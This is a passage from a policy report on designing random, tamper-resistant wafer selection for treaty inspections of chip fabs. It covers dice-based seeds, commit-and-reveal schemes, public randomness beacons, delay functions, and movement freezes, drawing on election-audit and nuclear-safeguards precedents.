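Most practice now combines the two. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to hash and upload their ballot lists by the tenth day after an election. On the thirteenth day, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times, and a generator based on the SHA-256 hash function expands the result into a list of ballots to audit. A treaty could copy almost all of this procedure, but not the three-day gap, because a fab's wafers keep moving, while Colorado's ballots are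 in sealed containers by then.

The delay between the roll and the inspection also matters. Hall found that many California counties drew their precincts weeks before auditing them, which allowed a cheater to avoid the chosen ones.

### How many digits a seed needs

A short seed lets a cheat plan around every possible draw. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) studies this problem for auditors who open a printed table of random digits at a random place and read on from there. A cheat with the same book doesn't know the starting place, but he can count how often each precinct appears in the table and tamper with those that appear least often.

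Rescorla simulated a table of 200,000 entries, with 1,000 precincts, ten of them under attack. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the ten, auditors would need to check 368 precincts if the selection were truly random, but 540, or 47% more, if the attacker had studied the table. For a 95% chance, the number rose from 258 to 340. He considered the advantage modest and probably not enough to decide whether an attack succeeded, but worth taking for anyone who was going to cheat anyway.

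Cryptographic generators did better than tables in his analysis for the same amount of randomness, because sequences from different seeds do not overlap the way readings from a table do. He concluded that the generators appear safe with seeds of modest size.

In the fab example, if the parties roll two ten-sided dice and feed the result to a generator, only 100 different samples are possible, and the operator can compute them all in advance. Each sample has a 97% chance of missing any given wafer, so about 475 of the 10,000 positions will appear in none of them. The operator can put its 100 violating wafers in those positions and be certain to escape detection. With three dice there are 1,000 possible samples, and almost every position appears in at least one. But an operator that uses the 100 positions drawn least often still raises its chance of escape from 5% to nearly 20%. With six dice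 the advantage almost disappears.

By this standard even the shortest seeds in current use are long enough. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) describes officials choosing ballots by livestreamed rolls of ten-sided dice. They planned to use a ten-digit seed, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026). Ten digits allow ten billion different samples, and no arrangement of wafers does noticeably better than chance against the full set. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Colorado use 20 digits, which takes perhaps another minute of rolling.

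### A generator that one side owns

The inspectors could save more time by bringing a device that prints random numbers, but the operator could not tell whether the inspectorate had programmed it to pick a particular customer's wafers. A rival state would have the same doubt about a device that the operator supplied.

A lottery fraud has shown that the doubt is reasonable. Eddie Tipton ran information security for the association of US state lotteries behind the Hot Lotto game. He planted code in its drawing computers that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year, and he pleaded guilty in 2017. Rigged numbers look like any others, so the results alone would not have exposed him.

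A generator run by one party can also fail without any dishonesty. In 2011 the US State Department voided its annual draw for diversity visas because a programming error had taken about 90% of the winners from the first two days of the month-long application period. The department could see that bias because it had all the applications. An operator shown only a list of 300 selected wafers could easily miss a smaller bias.

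### Sealed sheets

Calandrino and colleagues designed a procedure in which many people contribute to the seed and no one has to trust the others. Each participant receives five ten-sided dice of different colours and a sheet with ten rows. She may swap the dice for any she prefers. She rolls all five dice ten times in private at home and writes down the fifty digits. She then signs the sheet, seals it in an envelope, signs the envelope and drops it into a transparent locked box at the audit site.

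At the draw, officials open the envelopes in alphabetical order in front of observers, who may film every sheet. A computer hashes all the digits together to produce the seed, then expands the seed into the sample.

Fifty digits are many more than the sample needs. The surplus protects a participant who unknowingly uses bad dice. Even if each of her dice could land on only three of its ten faces, she could still produce more than 10^23 different sheets. A dishonest participant gains nothing by writing fifty zeros, because every honest sheet adds enough randomness on its own.

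This is stronger than a public roll, where one sleight of hand can spoil the result, but it depends on the box staying secure. Calandrino and colleagues assume that a participant can watch the box during the short time between dropping in her envelope and the opening. In a fab, the operator owns the room, locks and cameras, and an intelligence service can read a sealed letter, so the parties would have to keep the box in sight from the first envelope to the last.

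People outside the room have to rely on film and on the word of those who were there. A hash therefore works better than a sealed envelope for a rival government following from its own capital, because that government can check for itself that the revealed seed matches the hash.

### Commit and reveal

Parties can commit to secret numbers just as they can to wafer lists. With an operator state, a rival state and the inspectorate taking part, the procedure would run as follows.

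1. Each party makes a secret number of fifty digits, using dice or any other source it trusts.
2. Each party hashes its number together with its own name and the reference number of the inspection, and sends the hash to the other two.
3. When all three hashes have arrived, and not before, each party opens its number.
4. Everyone hashes the opened numbers again and checks that they match the commitments.
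5. The parties add the three numbers digit by digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The result is the seed.

Including each party's name in the hash prevents one party from submitting a copy of another's commitment and later revealing the other's number as its own.

The secret numbers have to be much longer than the seed needs to be, because everyone can see the hashes and try guesses until one matches, as they could with unsalted wafer entries. A state with 100,000 graphics processors could try every twenty-digit number in about a day, but no one could try every fifty-digit number.

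Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues explain in *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness* why the parties cannot simply announce their numbers and add them up. If the result is the last digit of the sum, whoever announces last can choose it. For example, if the operator announces 7 and the rival announces 4, an inspectorate that wants a 3 can announce 2, because 7 + 4 + 2 = 13. Commitments prevent this by making all three choose their numbers before any of them knows the others'.

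One honest and secret contribution is then enough to make the seed random. Suppose the rival rolls a fair ten-sided die and reports it honestly, while the operator and the inspectorate collude and choose digits that add up to 6. If the rival rolls a 0, the total ends in 6. If it rolls a 1, the total ends in 7, and so on up to 9, which gives 5. Each roll is equally likely and leads to a different final digit, so each final digit is equally likely too. The same is true whatever the colluders' digits add up to, and they had to fix those digits before they knew the rival's roll. The argument applies to each of the fifty digits, so the whole seed is random.

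Any party worried about the draw can therefore protect itself by rolling its own dice honestly. That includes the operator, whose number prevents the other two from rigging the draw to select a customer's wafers. A fourth state that trusts none of the three could ask to contribute as well.

The argument fails if the honest party's number leaks or comes from a predictable generator. A delegation would do better to bring a number from home than to generate one on a laptop inside the operator's building.

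### The last party to open

The three parties cannot open their numbers at exactly the same instant. If the rival and the inspectorate open theirs first, the operator knows all three numbers and can compute the seed and the 300 selected wafers before anyone else. If the selection includes any of its violating wafers, the operator can withhold its number and claim that its computer has crashed.

Although the operator cannot choose the seed, it can reject one, and if the parties start again with new numbers, it can keep rejecting seeds until one suits it. The retry formula from the start of the report then applies. Plain commit and reveal is unbiased in any single completed run, but not when the parties repeat it until they get a result, a distinction that Syta and colleagues make.

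Carrying on without the missing number limits the operator to two seeds, one that includes its number and one that doesn't, so its chance of escape rises from 5% to only about 10%. If several contributors work together, each can open or refuse, so two of them have four seeds to choose from and five have 32. With 32 seeds, the violation escapes about 80% of the time. Inviting more states to contribute makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but it also gives a bloc of allies more seeds to choose from.

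Richard Cleve, a computer scientist, proved in 1986 that no exchange of messages between two parties alone can remove this problem. Suppose the operator state and a rival exchange messages to agree on heads or tails. At every stage, each needs a fallback answer in case the other walks out. The two fallback answers are independent before the first message, so they agree only half the time, but they must always agree after the last one. Some message in between must therefore bring them noticeably closer to agreement, and at that point one side knows more about the outcome than the other. That side can bias the result by walking out when it dislikes what it sees. Adding rounds makes each step smaller, but the bias shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the number of rounds and never reaches zero.

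The theorem concerns protocols in which the parties exchange messages, so it applies to two treaty states that have no inspectorate and want to draw the number remotely, but not to a die that both sides watch. With three or more parties, the bias can disappear if more than half of them are honest.

### Making a refusal useless

The most direct remedy is to treat a refusal to open a commitment as a refusal of the inspection. The penalty must be at least as severe as the one for a violating wafer, because an operator that sees its violating wafers in the sample will choose the lighter penalty. But a real computer failure could then cause an international crisis. Requiring each party to leave a paper copy of its number in a sealed envelope on the table would remove most excuses, but would bring back the need to guard envelopes. The penalty also doesn't work against a rival state that refuses,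 because nobody is inspecting the rival.

Another remedy is to use zeros as a fallback value for any number that a party does not open by the deadline. Nobody can then block the draw, but a party that withholds its number can still choose between two seeds, as described above. The inspectors can compensate with a larger sample. In the running example, drawing about 360 wafers instead of 300 restores the 95% chance of detection even if the operator always gets to pick the better of two seeds. This only works if the number of possible refusals is small and fixed, so it suits three parties much better than thirty.

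The operator can easily be required to open its commitment first, so that it can't learn the result in time to refuse. Whoever opens last can still refuse after seeing the result, but a rival state has less use for that advantage. A rival that wants one particular wafer for its engineers would raise its chance of getting it from 3% to about 6%. The inspectorate should probably open second, in case someone there is helping the operator. None of this helps if the rival is secretly the customer for the undeclared chips.

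Secret sharing goes further and takes the power to refuse away. It splits a secret so that a set number of people can rebuild it together and fewer learn nothing. For three parties it can work with a straight line. Say the operator's secret is 7. It picks a random slope, for instance 3, and draws the line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The heights after one, two and three steps are 10, 13 and 16. The operator gives one of these points to each of the other parties and keeps the third. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 7 where it began. A single point tells its holder nothing, because a line through it could have started anywhere. (Real systems do this with very large numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock.)

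Each party shares its secret in this way before anyone opens a number. If the operator then refuses to open its number, the rival and the inspectorate can combine their two points to open it. The operator can still walk out earlier, but it doesn't yet know the seed and has no reason to prefer one outcome.

A dishonest party could hand out points that do not lie on one line, so that the others cannot agree on its secret. Verifiable secret sharing deals with this by having each party also publish codes that the others can use to check their points. Syta and colleagues describe a full procedure of this kind, called RandShare. After a certain stage, the result is fixed and the honest parties can always finish. Over a network that may delay messages, RandShare needs four participants to tolerate one dishonest participant, so a fab draw run between capitals would need a fourth contributor.

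The computing is not an obstacle. Syta and colleagues say that protecting a group of about ten is relatively straightforward, and they built a prototype for much larger groups. With 512 servers around the world, it produced a random number in about four minutes, along with a four-megabyte record that took 76 seconds to check.

Secret sharing allows a new kind of collusion. If any two of the three parties can open a refuser's number, they can also open an honest party's number early. An operator with an ally in the inspectorate could learn the rival's secret as soon as the points had gone out, compute the seed, and start moving wafers while the rival still thought the draw lay ahead. Under plain commit and reveal, the two conspirators would have to wait for the rival to open its number. Treaty drafters should therefore use secret sharing if they expect refusals, but not if they are more worried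 about a corrupt inspectorate, unless something else stops the operator from moving wafers before the draw.

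## Using public randomness beacons

Commit and reveal convinces the parties that contribute a number, because each knows it chose its own number honestly. A state that contributed nothing can check the arithmetic afterwards, but it can't rule out that all the contributors colluded. A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, offers that state better evidence. The parties at the meeting don't produce the number, and any state can look it up by its time stamp, even ten years later.

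### NIST, drand and quantum sources

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a prototype beacon in 2013. It now publishes 512 random bits every minute, or about 154 decimal digits. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) sets out the format. NIST signs and time-stamps each release, called a pulse. As in Perry's warhead records, each pulse also contains a hash of the previous one, so NIST can't alter an old pulse undetected. Extra links to the first pulse of each hour, day, month and year let a checker connect two pulses 50 years apart through fewer than 200 others.

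These checks show what NIST published, but not that the number was random or that nobody at NIST knew it in advance. Users have to trust NIST on both points. In *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, the cryptographer Joseph Bonneau (2025) describes centralised beacons such as NIST's as having "no verifiability whatsoever". The format is still a draft. NIST said in January 2025 that it was continuing to develop it, and was still updating the project's web pages in 2026.

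drand spreads the trust over many organisations. It is software that lets a group produce random numbers jointly, and the group that runs the main public network, the League of Entropy, includes universities and companies. In March 2025 Bonneau counted 20 participating computers, any 11 of which could produce a value. The original network publishes every 30 seconds. A faster one, quicknet, has published every three seconds since August 2023, according to Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*.

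The members hold shares of one secret key, split much like the secret on the straight line in the previous section, except that recovering it takes 11 points. In each round, at least 11 members sign an agreed message with their shares, and the combined signature yields the random value. Cloudflare, an internet company in the League, explains that each message has only one valid signature, whichever members produce it, so the members can't try several signatures and keep the one they like. Anyone can check the result with a single public key.

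Eleven members acting together can compute every future value without anyone outside noticing, though they can't choose the values. Changing the membership would not stop them, because the new members receive shares of the same key.

That danger has come up in practice. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a bug, present from June 2024 until February 2025, that let one member's computer issue commands on behalf of the others. A rogue member could have expelled the rest one by one, lowered the number of shares needed, and recovered the whole key. McClurg is confident that nobody did this on any major network, since the expulsions would have been obvious. He also says drand has not managed to fund rewards for people who report bugs.

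The other recorded failures are mostly interruptions and botched upgrades. The operators restarted the network from scratch in July 2020, with some downtime. In December 2020 a bug stopped them from adding four computers, but the network kept producing random values, according to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020). In early 2024 a test network stopped producing values before an upgrade. The drand status page showed 100% uptime for the main network over the 90 days to 28 February 2026. The milestones of a grant from Filecoin, a data-storage network that relies on drand, include upkeep for 2026, with quarterly key ceremonies and on-call staff.

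Quantum measurements can produce numbers that did not exist beforehand. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree et al., 2024) describes a beacon called CURBy, which NIST and the University of Colorado run with help from drand. NIST sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurements at random and records the result before a signal from the other station could arrive, even at the speed of light. If the results match in a way that no prearranged plan could produce, they cannot have been fixed in advance.

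NIST runs 15 million such trials in about a minute and posts a hash of the data. The university then converts the data into 512 evenly distributed bits, using a drand value generated after the data were fixed. Each party keeps its own chain of hashes, which includes hashes from the others' chains, so none of them can rewrite its part undetected.

In its first 40 days, CURBy produced a pulse in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or about 186 pulses a day. A pulse usually took between three and a half and five and a half minutes. The detectors must be re-cooled every day, so the experiment runs for only about 17 hours out of 24, and one refrigerator failure delayed it by about 40 hours. A power cut in December 2023 interrupted the service. Outsiders still have to trust the recording devices, and both institutions are American. NIST notes that a quantum computer could in principle produce randomness that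 people can verify without controlling the equipment, which would suit rival states better.

### The published statement

NIST's standard recipe for a public draw has three steps.

1. The inspectorate publishes a statement, *S*, of exactly what it will do.
2. At a future time given in *S*, everyone takes the beacon's value, *R*.
3. Everyone computes the seed as Hash(*S*, *R*) and uses it to run the selection program.

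According to Kelsey and colleagues, the inspectorate must specify in *S* the beacon, the exact pulse, the set of items, the number to draw, the program, and what happens if the pulse never appears. The program must use no other randomness or human judgement, so that the same seed always gives the same wafers. For a fab, the inspectorate might write that it will use the 06:30 NIST pulse to draw 300 positions from the operator's wafer list, skipping repeats.

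Hashing *S* together with *R* gives two fabs different selections even if inspectors use the same pulse for both. *S* has to be public before the pulse appears, because otherwise an inspector could easily pick a pulse that helps an ally. NIST publishes 1,440 pulses a day, and in the running example about 72 of them would give a draw that misses every violating wafer. Kelsey and colleagues advise anyone who has not published a statement in advance to use the noon pulse, so that nobody suspects them of choosing a pulse for its result.

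Their recipe would include hashes of all the supporting files in the statement *S*. In a fab draw, these would include the top hash of the operator's wafer list, and an operator with inside knowledge of the beacon could then steer the seed by changing its salts. The inspectorate should therefore depart from the recipe and refer in *S* to "the first hash received after 06:00" without quoting the hash itself.

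### The operator reads the beacon too

NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* suggests using the recipe for quality control, because auditors can't bias the choice of production lots and the company can't learn it in advance. In a fab, however, a few minutes' notice is enough to cheat. At 06:30 the operator's computer fetches *R*, runs the published program and has the 300 positions in under a second. The inspectors have the same list at the same moment, but they need five hours to collect the wafers at one a minute. In that time the operator has to replace only about three violating wafers, and it can move carriers without sending anyone into the cleanroom.

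A movement freeze, which bars moving wafers once inspectors announce themselves, would help, but an operator that got around it would still know which three wafers to target.

### Adding the inspectorate's secret

NIST describes a refinement in which *S* also contains a commitment to a secret value, which the user combines with the beacon's number and reveals later. NIST's purpose is to stop a dishonest beacon from predicting the seed. The same device hides the selection from the operator. An inspection could run like this:

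1. **Weeks before.** Officials at the inspectorate roll a fifty-digit secret, *K*, and publish its hash as part of *S*. They don't name the fab or the date. They write instead that the draw will use the first pulse on the hour or half-hour that comes at least five minutes after the operator commits to its list.
2. **06:00.** Inspectors arrive and ask for the list of every wafer on site at that moment.
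3. **06:20.** The operator publishes the top hash of the list and the number of entries.
4. **06:30.** The beacon publishes *R*. The inspectors compute the seed, Hash(*S*, *R*, *K*), on their own device and get 300 positions in a fixed order. They show them to nobody.
5. **07:00.** In the cleanroom, the inspectors ask for the first position. The operator opens that entry and hands over the wafer, and only then do they ask for the second.
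6. **12:00.** After sealing the last wafer, the inspectorate publishes *K*. Every treaty party can hash it, compare the result with *S*, and recompute the 300 positions.

By 06:30, an operator with violating wafers knows *S*, *R* and the hash of *K*, but it can't guess the fifty digits of *K*. Each request reveals one position and nothing about the next. To swap a wafer, the operator would have to act between the request and the handover, with inspectors watching. Its best chance is to steal *K*, which exists for weeks before the visit. Headquarters could reduce that risk by keeping *K* offline and sending it to the team over an encrypted satellite link only after the list is fixed.

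A corrupt inspector could cheat in a different way, by pretending that the secret *K* is lost. Suppose he is helping the operator and knows which positions hold violating wafers. At 06:31 he sees that the draw has selected three of them, so he reports that the file containing *K* is damaged. No other party can check the draw without *K*, so the visit has to start again with a new secret. This is another form of the last-to-open problem. The inspectorate can guard against a single corrupt inspector by keeping copies of *K* in several offices, but copies don't help if the whole inspectorate is corrupt.

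Timelock encryption can remove the inspectorate's choice over whether to reveal *K*. Quicknet makes this possible because the message signed in each round is the round's number, which is known in advance. The inspectorate encrypts *K* so that the signature for, say, the 18:00 round will decrypt it, and publishes the encrypted version along with *S*. When the League publishes that signature at 18:00, anyone can read *K*. If the inspectorate encrypted something else, everyone would then see that it didn't match the published hash, whether or not the inspectorate liked the draw. The treaty would have to treat a mismatch as a serious breach. The drawbacks are that 11 League members together could read *K* early, and that an inspection that ran past 18:00 would lose its secrecy.

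*K* should become public before the laboratory reports anything. Otherwise the inspectorate could wait for the results and withhold *K* if it disliked them.

An interested state that runs the beacon can do very little with it unless it also has *K*. It may know *R* a week ahead, or even choose it, but it can't tell which wafers any value of *R* would select. If someone at the inspectorate gives it *K*, it can try values until one produces the draw it wants. Kelsey and colleagues point out that their format makes it very hard to force a pulse into a particular pattern, since the effort doubles with each bit. But many different values would produce a draw that misses every violating wafer, and a state with *K* would find one in twenty tries on average.

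| Who is cheating | Can they learn the selection early? | Can they steer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | No | No |
| Beacon | No | No |
| Operator and beacon | No | No |
| Inspectorate | It knows the selection from 06:30 anyway | Only by refusing to open *K* |
| Operator and inspectorate | Yes, from 06:30 | Only by refusing to open *K* |
| Inspectorate and beacon | Yes, before the visit | Yes, completely |

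If the operator and the inspectorate collude, the draw is still random, but the operator has hours to act on the result. No way of producing the random number can prevent that, so the parties would need a movement freeze monitored by observers whom the inspectorate doesn't control.

### Delay functions

A delay function is a calculation that takes a known minimum time to run but is quick to check. It is meant to stop the last contributor from choosing a number to suit himself. The best-known design uses repeated squaring. In a small example, the computer starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, and whenever a result is 319 or more, it divides by 319 and keeps the remainder. This gives 4, 16, 256, 141, 103. Each step needs the answer to the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. A real delay function uses enormous numbers and billions of steps, and the computer that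 runs it also produces a short proof that others can check quickly.

Anyone who knows that 319 is 11 times 29 can skip most of the steps, so the designers must make sure that nobody knows an equivalent shortcut for the numbers used in practice. Chia, a cryptocurrency that has relied on delay functions since 2021, does its squaring in a mathematical structure called a class group, where nobody is known to have such a shortcut.

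In 2015, Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed Unicorn, a simple way to use such a function. Suppose several states each publish a number between 06:30 and 06:40, with no commitments. A computer combines the numbers and runs a one-hour delay function on them, and the output is the random value. The last state to publish can see all the others' numbers, but it must choose its own without knowing the result, because it has at most ten minutes and computing the result of any choice takes an hour. Nobody can block the result by withholding a number, because the calculation runs on whatever arrived by 06:40.

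This works only if no contributor can run the function much faster than everyone else. With a ten-minute window and a one-hour delay, a state with hardware more than six times as fast could finish before the window closed. It could then test many candidates in parallel and publish the best. Bonneau therefore says the public needs access to fast hardware for these functions. He also notes that somebody has to run them, and that the mathematical assumptions behind them are fairly new.

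The hardware assumption is especially problematic here because the operator manufactures chips. An operator only three times as fast as the inspectors would have the output after 20 minutes and could spend the remaining 40 moving wafers. A delay function makes the draw harder to manipulate but gives a fast operator a head start. Including *K* in the final hash removes the head start, because the operator would still not know the selection after finishing early.

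Delay functions also need at least one fresh random input from an honest party, because a state that controls the only beacon can start its calculations in advance and test many candidate beacon values in parallel.

Despite these drawbacks, the treaty's parties may have no alternative if they want to draw remotely and fear that most contributors are colluding. Cleve's theorem rules out a fair draw by ordinary messages in that case. Bonneau reports that he and three colleagues published a proof in 2025 that any protocol that escapes this limit must use some kind of delay function.

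The inspectorate could use the same idea for *K*. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency fund of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes "timed commitments", which the owner can open at once and anyone else can open with a slow calculation. But the operator could start that calculation as soon as *S* appeared. If *S* came out weeks before the visit, the calculation would have to take many weeks even on the operator's hardware, so timelock encryption looks more practical here.

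### A beacon that rivals would accept

China would be unlikely to accept a draw that relied on NIST's beacon alone, and the United States would presumably reject one that relied on a Chinese state beacon. The inspectorate's secret makes this disagreement easier to settle because, as the table shows, a dishonest beacon is dangerous only if the inspectorate is helping it. An operator therefore needs to believe only that the two aren't colluding. A Chinese fab might still suspect the inspectorate of working with NIST, and an American fab might suspect it of working with Beijing.

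The simplest solution is to use both. The format that Kelsey and colleagues designed allows for this, because each pulse includes a commitment to a random value that the beacon will reveal in the next one. To combine an American and a Chinese beacon, the parties would do the following:

1. At 06:30 both beacons publish a pulse. Everyone must have both within 45 seconds, before either beacon may release its next one.
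2. At 06:31 both publish their next pulse, which reveals the value committed to at 06:30.
3. Everyone checks that each revealed value matches its commitment.
4. Everyone hashes the two 06:30 outputs, the two revealed values and *S* together. In a fab draw, they would add *K*.

The result is unpredictable if at least one of the two beacons is honest. Either state could still wait a few seconds at 06:31, look at the other's value and withhold its own, in which case the recipe requires starting again. Bonneau warns about this weakness in combined beacons and suggests delay functions as a remedy. However, because the hash includes *K*, a state that doesn't have the inspectorate's secret can't tell whether withholding would help it, so refusing would only delay the selection by a few minutes.

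China does not appear to publish a beacon in this format, so it would have to build one. NIST has encouraged other countries to do so, and institutions in Chile and Brazil have run beacons based on its design.

The treaty parties could also run their own drand network, since the software is open source. With 20 states and a threshold of 11, two rival blocs of ten could each stop the network, but neither could predict its output. If one state changed sides, the larger bloc would hold the secret key and could predict every future draw without anyone else knowing. A treaty meant to last for decades would also be exposed to quantum computers, since a large enough one could work out drand's secret key from its public key. Cloudflare says the project would like to investigate protection against quantum computers.

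Stock prices and blockchains also produce public numbers that are hard to predict, with the advantage that no government publishes them. Bonneau considers their security unclear. He cites research showing that participants who help generate random numbers on Ethereum, a large blockchain, can profit by withholding their contributions.

### When the beacon fails

An operator who cuts the fab's internet connection at 06:29 only delays the inspectors. The beacon's 06:30 pulse will be the same whenever they read it, and headquarters can pass it on by satellite phone.

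The parties need to agree beforehand on what to do if the beacon fails to publish. Otherwise they would be choosing a new source when someone might already know its output. In *S*, the inspectorate could list the sources in order: the two state beacons at 06:30, the same pair at 06:45, drand at 07:00 and finally dice in the meeting room. A state that shut down its own beacon to force a change would again be unable to predict how this would affect the selection, as long as *K* was still secret. CURBy would make a poor first choice because of its daily cooling and because its physics experiment is on NIST's Boulder campus, which lost utility power in December 2025.

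The users' own software can also fail. On 16 September 2024, many computers on the Filecoin network could not verify drand's values and fell out of sync with the rest. The outage lasted two hours and 17 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024). In a fab, a similar fault at 06:30 would keep the inspectors from starting after the operator had committed to a wafer list, while the wafers kept moving. Each party should bring its own independently written program for checking beacon values and test it on an old pulse before the wafer list is due.

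## Choosing when to come and freezing movement

The inspectorate's sealed secret hides which wafers will be inspected, but not that inspectors are coming. An operator that learns of a visit early enough can remove every violating wafer without knowing which wafers will be drawn. In the running example, that means removing 100 wafers in four carriers. The wafers weigh about 13 kilograms in total and would fit in the boot of a car.

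Inspectors therefore need to time a visit so that they reach a wafer before the operator can move it, relabel it, or finish it and ship it.

### What notice has allowed

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear equipment and admit teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The second team reached Baghdad on 22 June. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Deception by Iraq Charged* (1991), the team told Iraq's foreign minister that it would name a site at seven the next morning and visit it before noon.

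The team arrived at the Abu Ghraib barracks at noon, but soldiers refused to let it in without written authorisation. From a distance, the inspectors could see cranes, trucks and forklifts at work. Soldiers turned them away again on 25 June. When Iraq admitted them on 26 June, the objects they had seen were gone. Iraq's ambassador to the UN blamed the delay on communication difficulties and Muslim holy days. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved until the inspection was over, but the Iraqis removed material anyway.

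On 28 June the team went to a second camp, at Falluja, without naming it in advance. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), guards again refused entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. The Iraqis had left so quickly that much of the equipment was uncovered.

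Surprise worked at Falluja because the equipment, which included magnets for enriching uranium, was so large that moving it took a hundred lorries, which could not be hidden. But an inspector on a water tower would not notice one car leaving a fab with four carriers' worth of wafers in the boot.

In a more recent case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that two of them worked for an American server manufacturer and the third was a broker. At their direction, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and sent large numbers of them to China in unmarked boxes.

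To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff, the accused allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. They later reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspectors came, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Commerce inspector never saw the real servers, which were already in China, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

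Random selection alone would not have exposed the dummies. If every box holds a replica with a plausible serial number, any sample will contain only replicas, so the inspector would have had to switch one on to detect them.

A fab operator could prepare the same trick with 100 compliant wafers marked with the identifiers of its 100 violating ones. It would swap all of them, so it wouldn't need to know which ones would be drawn. It would need only enough notice to make the swap and somewhere to put the originals.

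### Minutes, hours and months

A fab's overhead vehicles could make such an exchange quickly. Chipmakers seldom publish current delivery times, so any estimate is rough. *Modeling vehicle-free transport to enable elimination of bottlenecks*, an undated simulation study in Semiconductor Digest, found that a conveyor-like alternative to vehicles had to run faster than two metres a second to deliver on time. At two metres a second, a carrier would cross a 200-metre cleanroom in under two minutes.

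Suppose a delivery takes five minutes, including lifting and queuing. In two hours, the 80 vehicles in the fab area imagined earlier could make 1,920 deliveries, nearly five for each of its 400 carriers. The operator could also put its violating lots at the front of the queue. Fabs already give priority to urgent batches, known as hot lots. In *Preemptive Hot Lots Services and Modularized Simulation for Lot Delivery Time Estimation*, a thesis on 300-millimetre fabs, Wang studied how to transport hot lots with almost no waiting.

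The operator's options differ greatly in how long they take, and each needs its own countermeasure. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the operator does | Time needed | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a product name in the records | Seconds | A list committed before the notice |
| Moves a carrier to another building | Minutes | A movement freeze |
| Swaps violating wafers for prepared decoys | Minutes to hours | A movement freeze |
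| Takes wafers off site | Under an hour | A freeze with guarded exits |
| Finishes the wafers and ships them | Weeks to months | Random visits and a holding time |

Arriving sooner doesn't let inspectors reach the wafers before the vehicles can move them, because getting through the gate, showing papers and putting on cleanroom suits takes longer than a delivery. Short notice helps against slower ways of evading inspection, but stopping the faster ones requires a freeze on movement.

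### Mailboxes and holding times

Nuclear inspectors have a well-developed solution to the shipping problem. Uranium enters and leaves an enrichment plant in large steel cylinders. Inspectors can't be there for every cylinder, so they need a way to check a few and draw conclusions about the rest.

*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006), from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a three-part arrangement.

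1. Every day, the operator enters the status of its plant into a secure computer, called a mailbox, without knowing whether anyone will check that day's entry.
2. The operator keeps each declared cylinder on site for an agreed holding time.
3. Inspectors arrive on random dates, open the mailbox and compare the day's declarations with the cylinders.

The operator has to decide whether to lie about a cylinder before it knows whether inspectors will come, and it can't ship the cylinder until the period when they might come has passed.

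A shorter holding time requires more visits. Boyer and colleagues calculated combinations of the two that would give a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium, within a year. The IAEA treats that amount as significant when the uranium is low-enriched, the kind that power reactors use.

| Random visits a year | Holding time | Length of each visit | Visits × holding time |
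|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 192 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 200 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 196 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 198 |

The last column, which is not in Boyer and colleagues' paper, shows that if a cylinder stays half as long, inspectors have to visit about twice as often to have the same chance of finding it there. Boyer and colleagues thought that operators would probably not tolerate the longest holding time and that the IAEA would not want to make the largest number of visits. They preferred 10 to 14 visits.

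They also considered an operator that secretly processes uranium it never declared. No record of these cylinders exists, so inspectors have to arrive while they are connected to the plant. The chance of that is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *T*/*T*₀)^*r*

Here *P* is the probability of detection and *r* is the number of random visits in the year. *T* is the number of days on which undeclared cylinders are connected, and *T*₀ is the number of days on which the operator might dare to connect them.

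In their example, a fifth of the plant's capacity is undeclared. At that rate, producing the significant amount takes 18.4 days, so *T* is rounded up to 19. The operator knows that inspectors will be on site for the 14-day annual stocktaking and does nothing illicit then, which leaves 351 days for *T*₀.

A single random visit has a 19 in 351 chance, or 5.4%, of falling on a day when it would detect the violation, so it misses with probability 94.6%. The probability that 13 visits all miss is 0.946^13, or a little under 49%. Thirteen visits therefore detect the violation about 51% of the time, while twelve would detect it just under half the time.

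A more cautious operator would be easier to catch. If it hid only a tenth of the plant's capacity, production would take 37 days, and seven visits would be enough for a 50% chance of catching it. Boyer and colleagues make the same point without the figures.

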